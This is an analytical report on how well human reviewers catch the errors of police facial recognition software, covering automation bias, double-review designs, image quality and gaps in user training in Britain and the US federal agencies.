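The software in the 2015 study is out of date. In tests by NIST, the US standards institute, 2018 algorithms from at least 30 developers beat the most accurate one from late 2013. NIST attributed the improvement to deep neural networks. The share of searches that failed to find a matching face in the database fell from 4% in 2014 to 0.2% in 2018, according to the trade magazine Machine Design.

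Phillips and colleagues also tested four algorithms on their 20 pairs. One from 2015 had an AUC of 0.68, equal to the median student's. One from 2016 scored 0.76, and two from 2017 scored 0.85 and 0.96, the latter slightly above the median examiner's score. Commercial algorithms have since improved further. On photographs of the quality that governments typically use, they can miss fewer than 1% of true matches while wrongly matching fewer than one in a million pairs of different people.

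Older findings about people are still useful because human ability has not changed as the software has, but the faces that reviewers see have changed. Better software is more likely to include the right person in a candidate list, if that person is in the database, but the wrong faces on the list are also more alike. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), Clothier and colleagues compared lists from older and newer algorithms. With the newer lists, reviewers picked out the right person less often when that person was present, and wrongly chose someone more often when the person was absent.

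### False matches at three thresholds

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test of how well people catch the mistakes of current software. The researchers ran four commercial algorithms on 2,290 good photographs of 2,087 people and sorted the pairs of different people into three bands by the strictest threshold each pair would pass. Pairs in the lowest band would pass a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000 comparisons, but not one that lets through one in 10,000. The middle band ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000, and the highest from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

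The researchers took the three highest-scoring false matches from each band for each algorithm. They added three true matches per algorithm with low scores that were still above the highest band. The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each saw the twelve pairs from one algorithm, one at a time and without a time limit, and answered on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. The researchers counted "not sure" as "different".

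Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches in the lowest band and 21% in the highest. The share they missed therefore more than doubled, while the share they detected fell from 91.5% to 79%. In the paper's discussion, Edakoth and colleagues write that detection "dropped by more than half" in the highest band, which does not match these results. Reviewers recognised only 67% of the true matches.

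The errors become harder because a stricter threshold removes the least similar pairs first. The false matches that remain have the highest scores, and a pair that an algorithm scores as very similar often looks similar to a person too. There are also far fewer of them. Suppose the software makes a million comparisons between different people:

- With a threshold that lets through one false match in 1,000, it reports 1,000 false matches. At the rates in the study, reviewers would accept about 88 of them.
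- With a threshold that lets through one in 100,000, it reports ten, and reviewers would accept two or three.

Raising the threshold therefore prevents many more errors than it adds, as long as the number of comparisons stays the same. But a larger database needs a stricter threshold to keep the number of false matches per search the same, and reviewers then find each false match harder to reject. The laboratory test of the Metropolitan Police's algorithm implied a false match rate of about one in 60 million per comparison, far lower than any in this study.

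Missed true matches also matter. At these rates, reviewers of the 292 alerts in Western Australia would have accepted about two of the nine wrong ones and rejected around 93 of the 283 correct ones. False matches make up a larger share of those confirmed when most possible matches are wrong. If only ten of 100 possible matches were correct, these reviewers would accept about seven of the correct ones and 19 of the wrong ones, so nearly three in four of their confirmed matches would be false.

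### Why the choice of algorithm matters

The four algorithms were similarly accurate, but their false matches were not equally easy to spot. Edakoth and colleagues report two measures for each algorithm, calculated from the share of true matches that reviewers accepted, $H$, and the share of false ones, $F$:

$$d'=\Phi^{-1}(H)-\Phi^{-1}(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H)+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

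$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first measure, $d'$, is how well reviewers tell the two kinds of pair apart, and $c$ is how reluctant they are to answer "same person". Solving for $F$ gives

$$F=\Phi\left(-c-\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

and the published values then yield approximate acceptance rates for each algorithm's false matches.

| Algorithm | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
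|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 17% |

The researchers tentatively suggest that some algorithms rely on the same facial features as people. A pair that such an algorithm gets wrong is likely to fool the reviewer too. If an algorithm relies on features that people hardly use, two faces it scores as nearly identical may look quite different to a person. A force choosing between equally accurate products could therefore test which one's mistakes its reviewers can catch.

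That would need more pairs than this study had, because each figure in the table depends on just three pairs of faces. With about 200 reviewers per algorithm, the researchers could measure precisely how hard those three pairs were, but one pair of unusually similar faces could account for much of the difference between algorithms C and D. The overall rise from the lowest to the highest band is somewhat better supported, because it combines pairs from all four algorithms.

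The test conditions also differed from police work in ways that could make reviewers' accuracy in practice either higher or lower. Reviewers saw clear, front-facing photographs and single pairs, so the results may not carry over to CCTV or to long candidate lists. Choosing the highest-scoring pairs in each band made the task harder than it would be with typical false matches. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, which may have made reviewers readier to answer "different", whereas almost every live alert is correct. The researchers also did not show reviewers the algorithm's answer, which can influence what people see.

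### Poor images

Many probe images come from CCTV and show only a small, blurred face. Merino and colleagues measured how quickly human accuracy falls as images lose detail. They showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of police mugshots, half of Black men and half of white men. One photograph in each pair was clear. The researchers shrank the other until a set number of pixels separated the pupils, then enlarged it again. Participants had 15 seconds to view each pair.

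| Pixels between the pupils | Human accuracy | Average certainty | Algorithm's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Accuracy at five pixels was below the 50% that guessing would give, apparently because "unsure" counted as a wrong answer. People's confidence hardly changed between 30 pixels and 10, even though their accuracy at 10 was no better than guessing. A supervisor could not have used people's confidence to tell which images were too poor to judge.

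On the same pairs, an openly available algorithm was almost always correct, even at resolutions down to ten pixels. The software can therefore correctly match an image that is too unclear for a person to confirm, in which case the reviewer's approval adds almost nothing. Real footage may be harder for both people and the software, because the researchers only reduced the resolution and did not add the odd angles and bad lighting of a street camera.

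Even experts make many errors when images lack detail. In an earlier experiment by Norell and colleagues, summarised by Merino and colleagues, trained forensic experts got 94% to 99% of comparisons right with the best images and 45% to 54% with the worst. The three-day police course may have failed on casework images for the same reason, since trainees cannot compare features the images don't show.

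Merino and colleagues also describe the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whose lawsuit ended in the 2024 Detroit settlement. One of two algorithms ranked an expired driving licence photograph of Williams ninth among 243 candidates. Neither returned his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The analyst noted that the surveillance image was poor but reported several features consistent with Williams. A force could prevent some searches like this by refusing images with too few pixels between the eyes, a check that requires no skill at comparing faces.

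## What the algorithm's answer and a second reviewer change

A review adds information only if the reviewer makes different errors from the software or colleague being checked. A reviewer who confuses the same faces as the software will approve its false matches even after looking carefully. A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first also adds nothing.

Errors can overlap because a reviewer has seen someone else's answer and leans on it, or, without any influence, because some strangers look alike. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, compared people's similarity ratings with the scores of a highly accurate algorithm on 160 pairs of faces. People's average ratings correlated with the algorithm's scores at 0.54 for pairs that showed one person and 0.43 for pairs that showed two, though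 there were only 16 pairs of the second kind, too few for a reliable figure. Average ratings from separate groups of people correlated at about 0.9. Two individuals would agree less closely than two group averages, but people seem to share more of their mistakes with each other than with the software.

### How a label moves a judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers twelve difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some volunteers saw only the faces. The rest also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers.

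| Label on the pair | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

Volunteers who saw labels could still tell same-person pairs from different-person pairs about as well as those who saw none, so they had not stopped looking at the faces. The labels changed how much resemblance they required before answering "same". In the middle of the seven-point scale, the labels shifted answers by a full step, enough to turn "not sure" into "somewhat certain this is the same person".

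The label had almost the same effect whether volunteers were told it came from a person or a computer. A human label changed the share of false matches they accepted by 8.3 percentage points and a computer label by 8.7, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). Seeing a colleague's answer on the screen may therefore bias a second reviewer as much as seeing the algorithm's.

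The same effect seems to occur with candidate lists. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a perpetrator's face with three candidates, and randomly assigned the candidates high or low confidence scores. Participants rated whichever face had a high score as looking most like the perpetrator. In a parallel task, biographical details that hinted at guilt had the same effect, and participants most often misidentified the candidate paired with those details. A police force that hides the score but gives the reviewer the case notes therefore removes only one source of bias.

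The algorithm's answer influences reviewers more when faces are harder to compare. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people's judgements shifted further towards the algorithm's answer when the faces were masked. Blurred CCTV images may have a similar effect.

### Accurate software and less accurate teams

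Random labels are a poor guide to how people work with software that is usually right. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) tested 160 people on 40 pairs without help and on another 40 with a simulated system's answers. The researchers told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3% with the system's answers, but anyone who copied them all would have scored 95%.

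The system was right on 38 of the 40 pairs and wrong on two. The published averages show that participants got about one of those two right and wrongly overruled the system on two or three of the 38. On the pairs the system got wrong, people answered 78% correctly without help and about 55% when they could see the system's answer.

People who said beforehand that they trusted the system improved more overall, but they caught only 53% of its errors, compared with 67% for those who did not trust it. Fifteen of the 160 participants got every pair right with the system's help. Their unaided accuracy had averaged 86%, a little above the group's, so selecting skilled reviewers may help here too.

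Carragher and Hancock had found the same pattern in five experiments published in 2023. People did better when they used a system that was more than 90.5% accurate, but on average they never matched the system working alone. In two of the experiments, a system that was right 97.6% of the time raised people's accuracy from 75.8% to 85.0%.

These results do not mean that police would do better without reviewers. Half the pairs in such tests show the same person, whereas most retrospective searches do not find the suspect. Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to missing a suspect and wrongly identifying a stranger, but for someone facing arrest on a false match, the 55% matters more than the 91.3%.

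### When combining judgements helps

Reviewers can see the algorithm's answer before deciding, or they can rate the faces without it and have the two results combined afterwards. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) used this second method in *Unlocking the power of partnership*. They took ratings that 73 people, 27 of them facial examiners, had given to 84 face pairs without seeing any machine output. They converted an algorithm's similarity scores to the same scale, then averaged a person's rating with the algorithm's score for each face pair. They also averaged the ratings of two people.

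Averaging helped when the partners had similar accuracy, and the benefit shrank as the gap between them widened. Phillips and colleagues call this the proximal accuracy rule. They measured the benefit as the AUC of the average minus the AUC of the better partner. The algorithm's AUC was 0.947. The best results came from including people who scored up to 0.092 lower, so averaging with someone who scored 0.855 could still improve on the algorithm alone. Most people who scored below that made the result worse than the algorithm's answer alone.

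The researchers repeated the analysis on the 20 difficult pairs from the 2018 study of examiners and super-recognisers.

| Arrangement | Average AUC, 84 pairs | Average AUC, 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Everyone averaged with the machine | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Only people within the limit averaged with the machine, machine alone otherwise | 0.969 | 0.975 |
| People paired at random | 0.946 | 0.874 |
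| People paired to give the best overall result | 0.973 | 0.961 |

On the 20 pairs, including everyone was worse on average than using the machine alone. On the 84 pairs, including everyone helped on average, but a quarter of the human-machine combinations still did worse than the machine alone.

A simple model explains the rule and connects it to independence. Suppose the better partner can tell the two kinds of pair apart with sensitivity $d_1$ and the weaker one with $d_2$, their judgements are equally noisy, and the noise has a correlation of $\rho$. The average of their judgements then has a sensitivity of

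$$d_{\text{avg}}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

and it beats the better partner only if

$$\frac{d_2}{d_1}>\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}-1$$

If the noise in two partners' judgments is uncorrelated, averaging helps only when the weaker partner has at least 41% of the better one's sensitivity. The requirement rises to 73% at a correlation of 0.5, and averaging cannot help if the noise is identical. The limits that Phillips and colleagues found correspond to about 65% on the set of 84 pairs and 43% on the set of 20, both within the range the model allows.

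A police force could not simply adopt the figure of 0.092, because the limit on the 20 pairs was twice as large, at 0.188, and the researchers chose each limit on the same data they used to measure the gain. The force would have to test its own reviewers and software on its own kind of images. When someone fell outside the limit, the researchers used the machine's answer alone. A force cannot do that if the law requires a human decision, so it would have to find a better reviewer.

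### Two reviewers who must both agree

The AI Act's two-person rule does not average anything, but gives each reviewer a veto. If each reviewer accepts a share $p$ of some kind of match, and their decisions have a correlation of $r$, the share that both accept is

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p)$$

For example, untrained people in the test by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of the true ones.

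| Reviewers | False matches passed | True matches passed | Ratio of true to false rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 67% | 3.2 |
| Two, identical errors ($r=1$) | 21% | 67% | 3.2 |
| Two, correlation of 0.5 | 12.7% | 56% | 4.4 |
| Two, independent errors ($r=0$) | 4.4% | 45% | 10.2 |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second rejects about four in five of the false matches that the first accepted, but also a third of the true ones. Trained reviewers would probably do better, but unless they accepted every true match, adding a second veto would still lose some.

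Whether that price is worth paying depends on the mix of matches. Out of $N$ matches of one kind, the second reviewer rejects a further

$$N\,p(1-p)(1-r)$$

In the Western Australian trial, which had 283 correct alerts and nine wrong ones, two independent reviewers with these acceptance rates would stop one or two more false matches than a single reviewer but lose about 63 more correct ones. That is roughly 42 correct alerts lost for each false one stopped. If only ten of 100 possible matches were correct, as might happen in retrospective searches, the second reviewer would stop nearly seven false matches for each correct one lost. A higher correlation between the reviewers wouldn't change either ratio, because it reduces the additional false matches stopped and correct ones lost by the same proportion, but it also wouldn't reduce the time the second review takes.

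Even if two reviewers never communicate, their errors won't be fully independent, because some false matches fool most people and others fool hardly anyone. Suppose half of all false matches fool 40% of reviewers and the other half fool 2%. The average is still 21%, but two reviewers working separately would both accept 8% of the false matches, nearly twice the 4.4% in the table.

When Mueller and colleagues piloted their photographs, accuracy on individual pairs of photographs ranged from 23% to 97%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. A spread of that size would give separate reviewers an error correlation of about 0.1, and shared training or case notes could raise it. People who discuss a match may also make errors that are not independent. In an experiment by Dowsett and Burton that Howard and colleagues describe, two people working together did worse than independent errors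 would have predicted.

### Designs that protect independence

An organisation can try to keep errors independent by changing what reviewers see and who settles disputes. The times below assume 100 possible matches, ten of them correct, and 50 seconds per check, roughly the pace of the volunteers in the test by Edakoth and colleagues. They also assume the same acceptance rates as before and that errors are independent.

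| Design | Evidence from these experiments | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, score visible | Several tests, with bias towards the machine's answer | 83 minutes |
| One reviewer, score hidden | Tests with different tasks and no clear answer | 83 minutes |
| Second reviewer checks accepted matches without seeing the first answer | Tests of averaged ratings, but not of a double veto | 105 minutes |
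| One reviewer, ten decoys added | No direct test | 92 minutes |
| Two reviewers check everything, an examiner settles disagreements | Tests of each group's skill, but not of the whole arrangement | 2.8 hours, plus about 15 hours of an examiner's time |

Hiding the score costs nothing once someone has changed the software. Telling reviewers to ignore it seems less effective. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports that people in another study, *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, followed wrong labels even when the researchers had told them to disregard the labels.

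Italian police officers are sometimes told to ignore the similarity percentages that their national system shows beside each of the 50 faces it returns for a search. In *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026) gave 180 untrained people lists of 50 faces with the percentages visible, hidden, or visible with an instruction to ignore them. The abstract gives no result for the percentages, but it reports that when the right face was not in the list, people made fewer false identifications if they saw several faces together than if they saw them one at a time or in fours. Participants had first memorised the face they were looking for, so their task differed somewhat from an operator's.

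Some evidence also supports showing reviewers the score. Even without it, a reviewer who receives an alert knows that the software has matched the two images. Mueller and colleagues gave one group the algorithm's scores and another only its verdict, "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but people who saw the scores were less inclined to answer "same" and adjusted their confidence less when a score was close to the threshold. However, the algorithm made no errors on these pairs, so the experiment could not test whether a high score on a false match would mislead people.

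A compromise is to have the reviewer record an answer before seeing the system's. Hua and colleagues tested this on 129 people, who saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, answered, and then had a chance to revise. Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, while the simulated system alone scored 92.3%. When participants switched to the system's answer, they were right 92% of the time. But on the pairs that the system got wrong, they abandoned a correct answer in 138 of 774 cases. They switched in a third of such cases when they had been guessing and in 7% when they had been certain. Participants could not look at the faces again before revising, whereas most retrospective reviewers could.

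Recording the first answer therefore shows when a reviewer changes it after seeing the score, though it does not prevent the score from influencing them. A force could require another opinion whenever a reviewer changed "different" to "same". This would add a click per match, plus the time for those further opinions.

A second reviewer who receives only accepted matches knows that a colleague has already answered "same". To hide the first reviewer's answer, the force would have to mix in matches that the first reviewer rejected. Adding one rejected match for each accepted one would raise the total time from 105 minutes to about 126.

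Decoys are pairs the organisation knows to be wrong and mixes in with the real matches. They would be most useful at a live screen, where real errors are scarce. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of all pairs were mismatched, but only a quarter when half were.

The force in the Western Australian trial would have had to add 22 decoys to its 292 alerts to bring the share of wrong alerts up to 10%, which would have meant about 8% more checking. Raising the share to half would have taken 274 decoys and nearly doubled the checking. A few decoys could show a supervisor whether an officer ever rejects an alert, but they might not make the officer much more alert. The force would also have to make sure that nobody stopped a passer-by because of a decoy.

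Sending disagreements to an examiner could recover some of the true matches that a double veto loses. At the illustrative rates, two independent reviewers would disagree on about 34 of the 100 matches. Examiners in the proficiency test described earlier averaged 26 minutes per pair, so they would need about 15 hours to settle these disagreements. Super-recognisers took just over three minutes per pair and would need about two hours. On a candidate-list test, Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers scored 76%, not significantly more than the examiners' 69%. But the disputed pairs would be harder than average, and neither group's score on a general test shows how often it would settle them correctly.

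## What users understand about the technology

Someone who compares faces well can still misuse a facial recognition result. To avoid this, they need digital literacy, which here includes knowing what a match score means, which images are unfit to search, which errors are likely and for whom, and what police may lawfully do with a possible match. Reviewers and investigators both need all of this knowledge. Investigators may never open the software, but they often choose the image and decide what to do with the result.

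Most of this consists of facts and rules, so it should be easier to teach than the skill of telling two strangers apart.

### Scores and images

What a similarity score implies about identity depends partly on how many people the software searched. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a candidate with score $s$ is the right person:

$$\frac{P(\text{same}\mid s)}{P(\text{different}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{same})}{P(s\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{same})}{P(\text{different})}$$

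A user who sees only a score of 0.8 cannot tell how likely the candidate is to be the right person, because that also depends on the size of the database. Suppose a score of 0.8 is ten million times as common for two images of the same person as for images of two different people. Suppose also that the person in the CCTV still is in the database, and that every record is equally likely to be theirs before the search. A candidate who scores 0.8 then has a 99.9% chance of being the right person in a database of 10,000 records, but a 38% chance in a database of 16.5 million, the size of the Police National Database.

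Some users have to interpret scores from more than one system. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, Metropolitan Police staff search the force's own system first and turn to the Police National Database only if they find no match. If the two systems use different algorithms, an investigator who has learned what a high score looks like on one could misread scores from the other.

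Critics of the police can misunderstand similarity scores, as some officers do. In November 2026 the campaign group Big Brother Watch reasonably objected that some officers had treated "facial recognition probability scoring" as entirely accurate, but it was wrong to call a similarity score a probability.

Users also need to know when not to search. The software can return candidates for a poor image as readily as for a good one, and the investigator may not be able to tell from the list of names and photographs that the original was blurred. When a frame shows several people, the operator or the software may also pick the wrong face, so that the search finds a bystander. A user who understands these risks will ask for a better frame, mark the right person, or accept that the footage isn't suitable for a search.

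### Errors and permitted uses

In laboratory tests at one of its lower settings, the Police National Database's algorithm had a false positive identification rate of 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women, according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*. This rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a possible match.

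A rate of 4% or 5.5% may sound low to an investigator, but most searches are for people the database does not contain. Suppose police run 1,000 searches for each group, the right person is in the database in 100 of them, and the software finds that person 90 times. Any result from the other 900 searches is wrong.

| Group | Correct results | Wrong results | Share of results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
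| White people | 90 | 0.4 | 0.4% |
| Asian people | 90 | 36 | 29% |
| Black people | 90 | 50 | 35% |
| Black women | 90 | 89 | 50% |

The 100 and the 90 are assumptions, and the real figures may differ between groups. But with these numbers, an investigator whose experience was mainly with white suspects would have learned that the system is almost never wrong, and would be badly wrong to expect the same for a Black woman. LBC reported that women and people in their twenties were also more likely to appear in search results.

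Users' knowledge of the technology goes out of date. In November 2024 police chiefs announced a higher threshold for the database, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. Later that month they lowered it again after forces complained, as Biometric Update reported. An officer who took a course that month could have learned a setting that no longer applied a few weeks later. The Home Office now plans to replace the algorithm with one that, it says, showed no statistically significant bias in independent testing. Users will then have to relearn which errors and scores to expect.

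Finally, digital literacy includes knowing the legal status of a match. British police treat a match from a retrospective search as intelligence, meaning information that can direct an investigation. It does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. An officer may use it to decide whose phone records or alibi to check, but needs corroboration before acting against the person.

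### A super-recogniser at a new desk

About ten years ago Mike Neville, then a Metropolitan Police detective, founded a unit of super-recognisers, who compare CCTV images with custody photographs by eye. New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) gives figures that Neville obtained through a freedom of information request. Between April 2024 and March 2025 the force received 17,760 images of unidentified suspects and identified 10,431 of them. Software made 2,126 of those identifications, and people made the rest, about 80%.

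Neville, who has since left the force, uses these figures to argue for spending on staff instead of technology. They show that an officer can do much of this work without interpreting a score. The totals leave out how many images the force ran through the software and how many identifications were correct, so they don't show that people are more accurate.

Suppose an officer from such a unit moves to a desk where software supplies the candidate matches. An investigator sends her a blurred still of two women in a shop doorway. She is used to working from bad footage, so she enlarges the still and searches without asking which woman is the suspect. The top candidate, a Black woman, has a score of 0.82, which the officer takes to mean an 82% chance that the match is correct. She does not know that the system produces more false positives for Black women. The faces look alike to her too, so she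 writes "identified" in the file, and the investigator reads this as proof.

Her talent helps her avoid choosing a candidate who looks clearly different, but it does not help her realise that she may have searched for the wrong woman, that 0.82 is not a probability, or that her note should have described a lead that needs checking. She may also be too sure of herself, as super-recognisers in tests often were when they got a pair wrong.

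### What inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2025 the Home Secretary asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine retrospective facial recognition. In March and April 2026 inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police. In their report, published in November 2026, they found gaps in three of the four parts of users' knowledge. The fourth, knowledge of which groups face more errors, may simply not have come up in the published summaries.

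The clearest gap in users' understanding was about the legal status of results. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a possible match, but less experienced ones often understood this less well. Some did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence", as the report put it, according to LBC. In a few cases, officers had relied so heavily on the technology that they took inappropriate investigative action.

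The inspectors also found that staff had made results less reliable by uploading blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's coverage. Some officers took scores to be entirely accurate, according to Big Brother Watch's summary of the inspectors' report.

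One reason for these gaps is that forces have trained too few of the people who need it. Biometric Update reported that guidance and training exist mostly for operators of the Police National Database. The investigator who submits an image may have had no training, yet is expected to check the operator's answer. According to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*, a confirmed match goes to an investigating officer "who reviews it for accuracy". The government therefore treats this review as a safeguard, but HMICFRS found that investigators did not always receive the training and support they needed to understand what the technology can and cannot do.

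Operator training also had gaps, and even some licensed users of the database did not fully understand aspects of the technology. The investigators who understand it least may request a disproportionate share of searches, because less experienced investigators are more likely to request them.

The inspectorate's phrase "some investigators" could mean a handful of people or a large minority, and the seven forces may not be representative of the rest. However, the data protection regulator's audits are consistent with the inspectorate's findings. In March 2026, ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reported that its audits had found ways to strengthen staff training. Its later audit of the Metropolitan Police found that the force did not refresh its training in live facial recognition or officially record how many staff had completed it. The regulator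 still rated the force "reasonable" overall for both live and retrospective use.

HMICFRS recommended that by 30 June 2027 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police in England and Wales, review the training of database users and add guidance on facial recognition to the national training for investigators. The inspectors want mandatory training to follow by December 2027, and a new national facial recognition system to be in place by then. Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable who leads on the database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that work to strengthen training was already under way.

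Forces could correct the most serious misunderstanding without waiting for a training course, by printing on every result that it is a lead and that the investigator must find other evidence before acting. This would reach an officer in a small force who requests one search a year and has forgotten any training.

### The Home Office survey

The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection. It had 779 respondents, 13% of those eligible. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Roughly a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification.

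Many of the two-thirds in the first result may have taken a course years ago, because officers need training and a licence before they can search the database for faces. Police first gained the facial search in 2013 and the Home Office upgraded it in 2021, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the government's page on the tests of the algorithm. An officer who trained in 2014 and took no refresher would not have been taught about that upgrade or the threshold changes of 2024.

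If the 779 had been a random sample, the figure of one-third would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The larger problem is that 87% of eligible users did not answer. If a share $r$ of users responded, a proportion $p_R$ of them were wrong or unsure, and the proportion among everyone else was $p_N$, the true figure is

$$p=r\,p_R+(1-r)\,p_N$$

Because the response rate was 13%, the share of all users who were wrong or unsure depends largely on the non-respondents. If half of the non-respondents were wrong or unsure, the share would be 48%. If a fifth were, it would be 22%. The survey alone cannot rule out any share between 4% and 91%.

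It therefore matters who didn't respond. People who rarely search for faces had little reason to complete a questionnaire about it, and they probably know less than regular users. Officers who suspected that they didn't know the rules may have avoided questions about them. Both would make the true figure higher than a third. But people annoyed about a lack of training had good reason to take part, which would make the training result look worse than it is. Overworked staff may have skipped the survey whatever they knew. A third seems more likely to be too low than too high, but the Home Office could check by comparing respondents with other users on their number of searches and the date of their last course, using data it holds or could obtain.

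The survey also covered only database users, so it excluded investigators who send images to an operator and have no access to the database. The inspectors were particularly concerned about this group, so a survey of these investigators might well give a worse result.

Combining "wrong" and "unsure" hides a practical difference, because an officer who is unsure may ask a colleague before making an arrest, while one who wrongly believes that a match is evidence has no reason to ask.

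### Untrained users in American federal agencies

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022. GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that all seven started using these services without requiring any training in the technology. Six agencies had usable records, which showed about 63,000 searches, including about 60,000 made while they did not require training.

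Some of the people who made those searches may have taken an optional course, but at the FBI only 10 of the 196 staff who had used Clearview AI had completed facial recognition training. Clearview AI searches photographs gathered from sources such as social media. FBI officials had told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that staff in one unit had to take the training, but the FBI only recommended it.

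Senior managers at the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service and the firearms agency ATF did not know that their staff were using facial recognition. Officials at the three agencies told GAO that employees had signed up for free trial accounts. Together, the agencies ran roughly 7,700 searches, and all three had stopped by April 2023.

A training requirement did not guarantee training either. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the immigration agency ICE, began requiring training in March 2021. Over the following year, 15 of the 106 staff who used Clearview AI searched before they had completed the required courses. Those 15 made 569 searches, or 21% of the total, an average of 38 each compared with 23 for trained colleagues. Eleven of them finished the training later. HSI's managers were unaware of the problem because nobody checked the list of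 account holders against the training records.

The US Marshals Service dealt with the problem by cutting its active Clearview AI accounts from 103 to three, and all three remaining users completed the training. Everyone else now has to ask one of them to run a search. At about four hours per person, training three people takes 12 hours instead of 412, and the three also get more practice. But colleagues who request searches still have to know which images to send and what they may do with the results, so the Marshals could have the same gap in knowledge that inspectors found among British investigators.

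These findings are now out of date. GAO made ten recommendations, and by January 2026 it had closed seven as implemented, including all those on training. The FBI has required training since December 2023, and the course must follow guidance from the Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, which develops standards for comparing faces. In June 2024 HSI adopted a process to ensure that only trained staff can get a Clearview AI account, with an annual review. Customs and Border Protection's field operations office let its two services expire and introduced a compulsory online course for anyone who plans to use such a service.

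The three open recommendations concern privacy. Two require the Department of Justice to meet outstanding privacy requirements and evaluate whether its agencies follow the department's privacy process. The third requires the Department of Homeland Security to meet its outstanding requirements. When GAO closes a training recommendation, it confirms that an agency has adopted a rule or process, not that staff have learned anything.

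### What the courses contain

GAO's descriptions of the American courses show how much "training" can vary.

| Course | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ICE's general course | About 3.5 hours | Agency policy, capabilities and limits of the technology, problems with search images, privacy and civil rights |
| HSI's course on Clearview AI | 1 hour | How to submit an image and record a search |
| Clearview AI's course for the Marshals | About 4 hours, with an annual refresher | How to use the service and interpret possible matches, with example searches |
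| FBI's face comparison course | 24 hours | How to interpret results, compare features such as ears and eyes, and allow for ageing |

The FBI course teaches both face comparison and how to interpret the software's output. It lasts 24 hours, more than five times as long as ICE's two courses combined. But someone could spend that time learning to compare facial features and still not know whether they may arrest a person based on a match.

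ICE's general course deals more directly with unsuitable images and permitted uses. It teaches staff how low resolution or a partly hidden face can cause errors. It also teaches that they may not collect a photograph for searching solely because of the person's religion, ethnicity, political views or participation in a lawful protest.

The Marshals' course explains the confidence scores that Clearview AI assigns to possible matches. The company knows its own scores better than anyone, and staff probably learn more from going through real searches than from a slide. But the company also benefits commercially when customers trust the product, so an agency that buys such a course would do well to add its own material on error rates and legal limits.

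"Limitations of the technology" can mean anything from one sentence about errors to an exercise in which trainees estimate how many of 100 possible matches are wrong. A course's length is also a poor guide to how useful it is. A four-hour course could cover all four parts of digital literacy if it left feature comparison to another course. An hour of training each year might be more useful than a single long day because thresholds and algorithms change often.

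### Training and false confidence

More training could make people more confident without making them better. This happened in face comparison, where a half-day course that Towler and colleagues tested left trainees more confident but no more accurate. Courses on scores and legal rules may work better, because people can memorise a rule more easily than they can change how they see faces. But no experiment seems to have measured both knowledge and confidence before and after such a course.

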